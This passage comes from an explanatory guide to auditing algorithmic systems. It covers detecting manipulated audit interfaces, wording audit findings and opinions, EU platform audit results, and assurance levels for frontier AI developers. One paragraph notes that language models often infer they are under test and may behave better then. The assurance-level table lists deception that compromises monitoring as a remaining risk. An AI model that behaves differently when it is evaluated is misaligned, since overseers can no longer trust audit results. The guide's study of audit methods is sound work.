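3. The auditor matches the two sets and counts the contradictions.
4. The auditor reports separately on whether the ratio is acceptable and whether the two sets agree.

The researchers prove that an auditor who has only the official interface can't detect manipulation if the interface's answers meet the fairness threshold. Sending more cases doesn't help, because the auditor would only measure the false answers more precisely.

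An auditor can rarely match the two sets perfectly. For example, a hiring tool's official interface might have a field for the applicant's sex, while the public form has only a name field. The auditor then has to guess the sex from the first name. Wrong guesses will produce some contradictions, so the method allows for a certain number of them.

Let q be the proportion of cases in which an honest company would appear to contradict itself because of matching errors, and let n be the number of cases compared. The number of contradictions, I, then follows a binomial distribution. The auditor finds the smallest limit I₀ for which

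P(I ≤ I₀) ≥ 95%

and treats more than I₀ contradictions as evidence of manipulation. An honest company would exceed the limit no more than 5% of the time.

For example, suppose the matching is right 94.2% of the time, so q is 5.8%, and the auditor compares 127 cases. Matching errors should produce about seven contradictions, with less than a 5% chance of more than 12. Nine contradictions would be unremarkable, but 20 would be strong evidence that the official interface and the live service give different answers. If the matching were perfect, a single contradiction would be enough to show this.

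The researchers tested the method on census data with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. In the live version, women received a positive result at 24% of the rate for men. The simulated company changed some of the women's results in the official interface to make this ratio appear to be 80%. When the auditor used 127 of 750 queries to compare the two versions, the method detected the manipulation 70% of the time. With a fixed number of queries, making more comparisons leaves fewer queries for measuring the impact ratio.

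This was a simulation. The method requires the auditor to estimate the matching errors from an independent source such as a census, because an inflated error rate from the company would make real contradictions look normal. It also requires the live service to treat the auditor like any other user.

An official interface sometimes differs from the live service. The current version of the paper cites discrepancies that researchers found between TikTok's official interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. Such a difference doesn't prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

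*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that researchers could not reproduce chatbots' behaviour with the settings available through the programming interface. A chatbot's operator may add instructions, search results, personal details about the user or a filter on the answers. The operator may also send different questions to different models. An auditor who finds that the chatbot and the programming interface give different results should ask for the configuration of both before accusing the company of cheating.

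A language model may behave differently under test even if the company is honest. Recent models often infer that they might be in a test, so good behaviour in an audit is weaker evidence of how they behave with ordinary users, and records from real use are more valuable.

### Limits of outside evidence

Outside evidence often covers only a few cases, which are rarely a random sample. NHTSA's 62 complaints are enough to justify an investigation into FSD, but dividing them by 2.88 million vehicles would not give a failure rate, because many drivers never complain, some complaints may be mistaken and some owners hardly use the system. Similarly, a dozen test accounts can prove that a platform showed a harmful video to an account with a stated age of 13, but they can't be used to estimate how many real children saw it.

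The law can also prevent an auditor from collecting the evidence. *Web Scraping for Research* warns that using an undocumented interface may break a website's terms of service, and that the site may block the researcher or take legal action. Data that users donate may include messages from other people who haven't agreed to share them. A regulator can often demand evidence that a private auditor can't collect, so an auditor who meets such a barrier may do better to report it to the regulator than to work around it.

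Perhaps the most serious limit is that outsiders usually can't see all the inputs. If a chatbot's answers change overnight, researchers who see only the answers can't tell whether the company changed the model, the instructions or something else. The same problem can arise with a single loan decision. An auditor who had only the applicant's form for application 20417 would conclude that the lender had wrongly refused her, because the form doesn't include the credit bureau's higher figure for her repayments.

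## Reporting what the evidence supports

After the tests, the auditor has to tell a regulator or the public how far the evidence supports the lender's three claims. Most readers will never see the records, so they depend on the wording of the report. It can lead them to think that the lender is free of faults the auditor never looked for, or that it has faults the records don't prove.

### The parts of a finding

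An auditor's finding usually has five parts. The criterion is the requirement, the condition is what the auditor found, and the evidence is how the auditor knows. The cause is why the condition arose, and the effect is what resulted from the condition. The cause is often the least certain part, so the auditor should state it separately and say when it is unknown.

For claim A, suppose the auditor's stratified sample, of 100 applicants with short credit histories and 100 others, contained 22 wrong notices. Eighteen of them left out the age of the applicant's accounts, because the lender's software has no wording for that reason. Together with the earlier results for claims B and C, this gives the following findings:

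| Part | Claim A: reasons in notices | Claim B: human review | Claim C: approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Each notice gives the main reasons under the lender's stated method | For each score from 910 to 919, a person opens the file and enters a decision before the refusal goes out | No group's approval rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's |
| Condition | 22 of 200 notices were wrong; the lender can't show the reasons for another 180 | 240 of 2,400 refusals broke the rule; about 60 more have no record of a review | The impact ratio was 0.85 overall and 0.57 for refinancing |
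| Evidence | Reasons recalculated for two random samples | Computer check of every logged refusal | Outcomes of all 40,000 applications |
| Cause | No wording for account age in 18 cases; unknown in four | The software accepts decisions on unopened files; the reason for late reviews is unknown | Unknown for the refinancing gap |
| Effect | Applicants may try to fix the wrong problem | Applicants didn't get the review that the lender claimed | Claim met, but refinancing needs investigation |

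Reporting that "11% of the lender's notices gave wrong reasons" would overstate the finding on claim A, because 11% is the sample's unweighted error rate. The weighted estimate is 3.5% of logged refusals. This estimate is also rough, because only two of the wrong notices went to applicants without short credit histories, and the true error rate for that group could be from about 0.2% to 7% at 95% confidence. A better conclusion is: "Claim A is false. An estimated 3.5% of logged notices gave wrong reasons, but the true rate could be much higher or lower. The lender could not show the reasons for a further 180 refusals."

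For claim B, the auditor could write: "Claim B is false. In 240 of 2,400 refusals, nobody completed the required review before the notice went out. In about 60 more, the lender has no evidence of a review. The records do not establish how carefully reviewers read the other 2,100 files." Saying that a person properly considered those 2,100 refusals would be too favourable to the lender, because 300 of the reviews took less than ten seconds. Saying that the lender sent 300 refusals without a review would be too harsh, because about 60 of those only lack a record.

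For claim C, the evidence supports only this statement: "Claim C is correct for the quarter as a whole, with an impact ratio of 0.85. The ratio for refinancing was 0.57. The audit did not establish the reason for that gap or whether it is lawful." Writing that "the lender's model treats all groups fairly" would overstate the evidence.

### Four kinds of opinion

An opinion is the auditor's overall judgement on a claim. Accountants use four kinds:

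| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example for claim A |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The evidence is sufficient and shows no deviations that matter | The records are complete and every sampled notice is correct |
| Qualified | The claim holds except for a limited part, which the auditor specifies | Every sampled notice is correct, but 180 refusals are missing from the log |
| Adverse | The evidence shows that the claim is false in a way that affects it as a whole | Notices of several kinds give wrong reasons |
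| No opinion | The auditor lacks evidence, and the gap could affect the whole claim | The lender has deleted all the calculated reasons |

Auditors need a limit above which deviations matter. The European Commission's regulation on platform audits calls this limit the materiality threshold and requires the audit report to include the threshold that the auditor set before testing. An auditor who chose it afterwards could decide that 22 wrong notices were tolerable. Claims A and B allow no deviations, because the lender made a promise about "each" refusal. The findings above warrant an adverse opinion on both claims. Claim C warrants a clean opinion, with the refinancing ratio printed beside it.

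### Reasonable and limited assurance

The strength of an opinion also depends on how much work the auditor did. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a conclusion directly, such as "in our opinion, claim C is correct". The European Commission defines this level as "high but not absolute". It isn't a statistical confidence level. A sample can give 95% confidence about an error rate, but the auditor also has to judge whether the records are genuine and the criterion is right, which no sampling formula covers.

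Limited assurance takes less work, often mainly interviews and comparisons of figures. The auditor words the conclusion negatively: "nothing came to our attention to suggest that claim B is false". An auditor who interviewed the reviewers and read the lender's policy might honestly write that sentence, even though reviewers never opened 220 of the files.

### What other reports and certificates cover

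An organisation may answer an auditor's request with a report or certificate it already has. A common one is a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually several months to a year, and lists the accountant's tests and results.

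If the lender's software vendor has a Type 2 report that covers changes to its programs, the auditor has some reason to trust the vendor's version history. The report wouldn't normally show that any refusal notice gave the right reasons. A Type 1 report would be weaker evidence, because it covers the design of controls on a single date, and the vendor might not have followed them afterwards.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures for correcting problems. The certifier may look at some cases to see whether the procedures work but does not certify individual decisions, so the lender could have sent all 22 wrong notices while holding a valid certificate.

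Some newer products add technical tests. Desai, who runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance, describes one in *Schellman CEO* (2026). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, and includes new tests every quarter.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced the largest public collection of such opinions on technology companies. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each legal obligation.

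Delegated Regulation 2024/436 requires auditors to examine more than a platform's policies. For each obligation, they must first assess the risk that the platform will break the rule, that its controls will miss a false or incomplete statement, and that the audit will miss one too. They must then test the controls and separately analyse evidence of compliance, such as digital records and logs. If they have reasonable doubts about what the platform told them, they must run further tests, including on its algorithms where relevant. They must use representative samples and justify the sample size and selection method in their report.

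KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG carries out some of these audits itself.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 84% | 83% |
| Obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

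The overall opinions look much worse than the conclusions on single obligations because one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 30 obligations and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it would have an 84% chance of failing at least one. Readers can therefore tell little from a negative overall opinion about how well a platform complies, and they need to see the conclusion on each obligation.

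The counts also vary. KPMG's 84% for 2024 corresponds to 16 of 19 reports, but Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 as negative, including both adverse and qualified opinions. In 2025, 19 platforms received a negative opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

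In 2025, auditors gave more negative conclusions on Article 16(5), which concerns individual decisions, than on any other obligation. When someone reports illegal content, the article requires the platform to tell them without undue delay what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. The conclusion was negative in 43% of reports.

As of 1 December 2026, the third round was incomplete because platforms had not published all of their documents (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). ChatGPT will join a later round because the Commission designated it a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Its first audit period starts four months after it was notified, and the auditor then has up to a year to complete the report, so it may not be ready until about December 2027.

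### Where auditors reached no conclusion

In the 2025 round, auditors most often failed to reach conclusions for Zalando, Facebook and Instagram. They cited insufficient evidence at Zalando, an online fashion shop, while the main reason at Facebook and Instagram was that the Commission was still investigating both platforms.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that auditors in the first round also gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had properly assessed and reduced the risks their services pose to society. An industry group to which several large audit firms belong had advised members to withhold conclusions in many such cases because, it said, the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditor hadn't seen. Albert suspects the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with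 them.

The stated reason is weak as a general rule, because a regulator might always hold evidence that an auditor lacks, and the auditor can deal with this by specifying what the opinion is based on. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, reached negative conclusions on X's handling of these risks while the Commission was investigating it. FTI reached no conclusion on another obligation, to keep the documents that support X's risk assessments, because it couldn't verify that X had kept or even created them. This is a much better reason for reaching no conclusion, since the missing evidence was what the auditor had to check.

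The trend is also harder to interpret because auditors sometimes withheld a conclusion. KPMG's three percentages for single obligations add up to 100%, so they exclude these cases. Part of the fall in negative conclusions could therefore come from auditors declining to reach any conclusion. In 2025, every conclusion X's auditor reached was positive, some with comments. KPMG reports that the overall opinion on X was still negative because of the number of investigations. This is hard to reconcile with the regulation, under which a negative opinion follows from a negative conclusion.

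### Who chooses the auditor and the criteria

The platform selects and pays its auditor. To protect the auditor's independence, the regulation forbids interference, requires the platform to check for conflicts of interest and makes the contract part of the report. But it doesn't prevent a platform from replacing a critical auditor.

After the first round, X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about the law and the possibility that the Commission would reach a different view. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld conclusions on the matters under investigation. Albert accepts that the law doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor, and that other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically. His evidence doesn't establish X's motive, but the change left the next report without an independent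 opinion on the matters under investigation.

An auditor can also criticize a client without losing it. FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors two years in a row. Pornhub refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy, and FTI rejected the argument.

Critics also object that platforms influence the audit criteria, because auditors base them on the platforms' own benchmarks. Albert found that first-round auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process. For example, platforms must assess risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether a particular launch should have had an assessment. In the auditors' defence, the obligations were new and nobody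 had settled what compliance meant. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts the platforms' benchmarks among the useful disclosures in the reports, because outsiders can at least see the standard and dispute it.

A regulator can reduce this problem by publishing its own criteria. In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with those guidelines.

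### Assurance levels for frontier AI developers

Developers of the most capable models present a harder problem, because an outside auditor may see only one model while the company trains and uses others internally. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers would know how much an audit could have detected:

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
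|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with safety filters on and off; some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; decision and incident records; interviews across departments | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
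| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's computers; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, and the conclusion has to reflect that. The paper's example conclusion covers only a three-week evaluation through an API, in which "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations and checks that the audited model is the one in use. The level measures confidence, not safety, so an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

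Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 no earlier than 2027. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that his organisation has plans for pilot audits.

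A larger trial may follow from an agreement between the White House and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. Desai points out that the agreement doesn't define who is qualified or what counts as independent. A company could therefore keep the promise either by hiring a firm for a few weeks of API tests or by giving one access to its internal records for months.

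More access can also threaten independence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish their findings. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because the evaluators would come to see themselves as colleagues. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the published findings, though Amodei rules out removing a finding just because it is unfavourable. Readers could better judge these removals if the evaluators published how much the company had removed and why.

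### Reading an audit report

A reader can judge most audit reports by looking for six things:

| Look for | A clear statement by the lender's auditor | What a vague report might hide |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1 January to 31 March 2026 | A fault that began the day after |
| Versions | Both models used in the quarter, tested separately | Tests of only the newer model |
| Population | 12,000 refusals, counted from the email service's list | A count taken only from the log |
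| Sample | 100 random refusals of applicants with short histories and 100 others | Files that the lender picked |
| Missing records | 180 refusals from 16 and 17 February | A gap that the auditor left out of the error rate |
| Source of the evidence | Lender's logs, checked against the email service and the credit bureau | Only the lender's own statements |

Audit reports often cover an older period than their publication dates suggest. The report that X (2025) published in late November covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, a period that had ended about five months earlier. Both this report and the one that Google (2025) published for Google Play include a statement by the company's management as well as the auditor's report. The management's statement is the company's claim about itself, so a journalist who quoted it as the auditor's conclusion would be misreporting it.

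The method matters as much as these six items, but KPMG found that platform auditors disclosed it inconsistently, and some didn't specify how they had tested each obligation. For systems that change often, the report should also state what would invalidate its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding should lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions no longer holds. The lender's auditor could write that the finding on claim A applies only to the two model versions tested and lapses if the lender changes the model or its method for choosing reasons.
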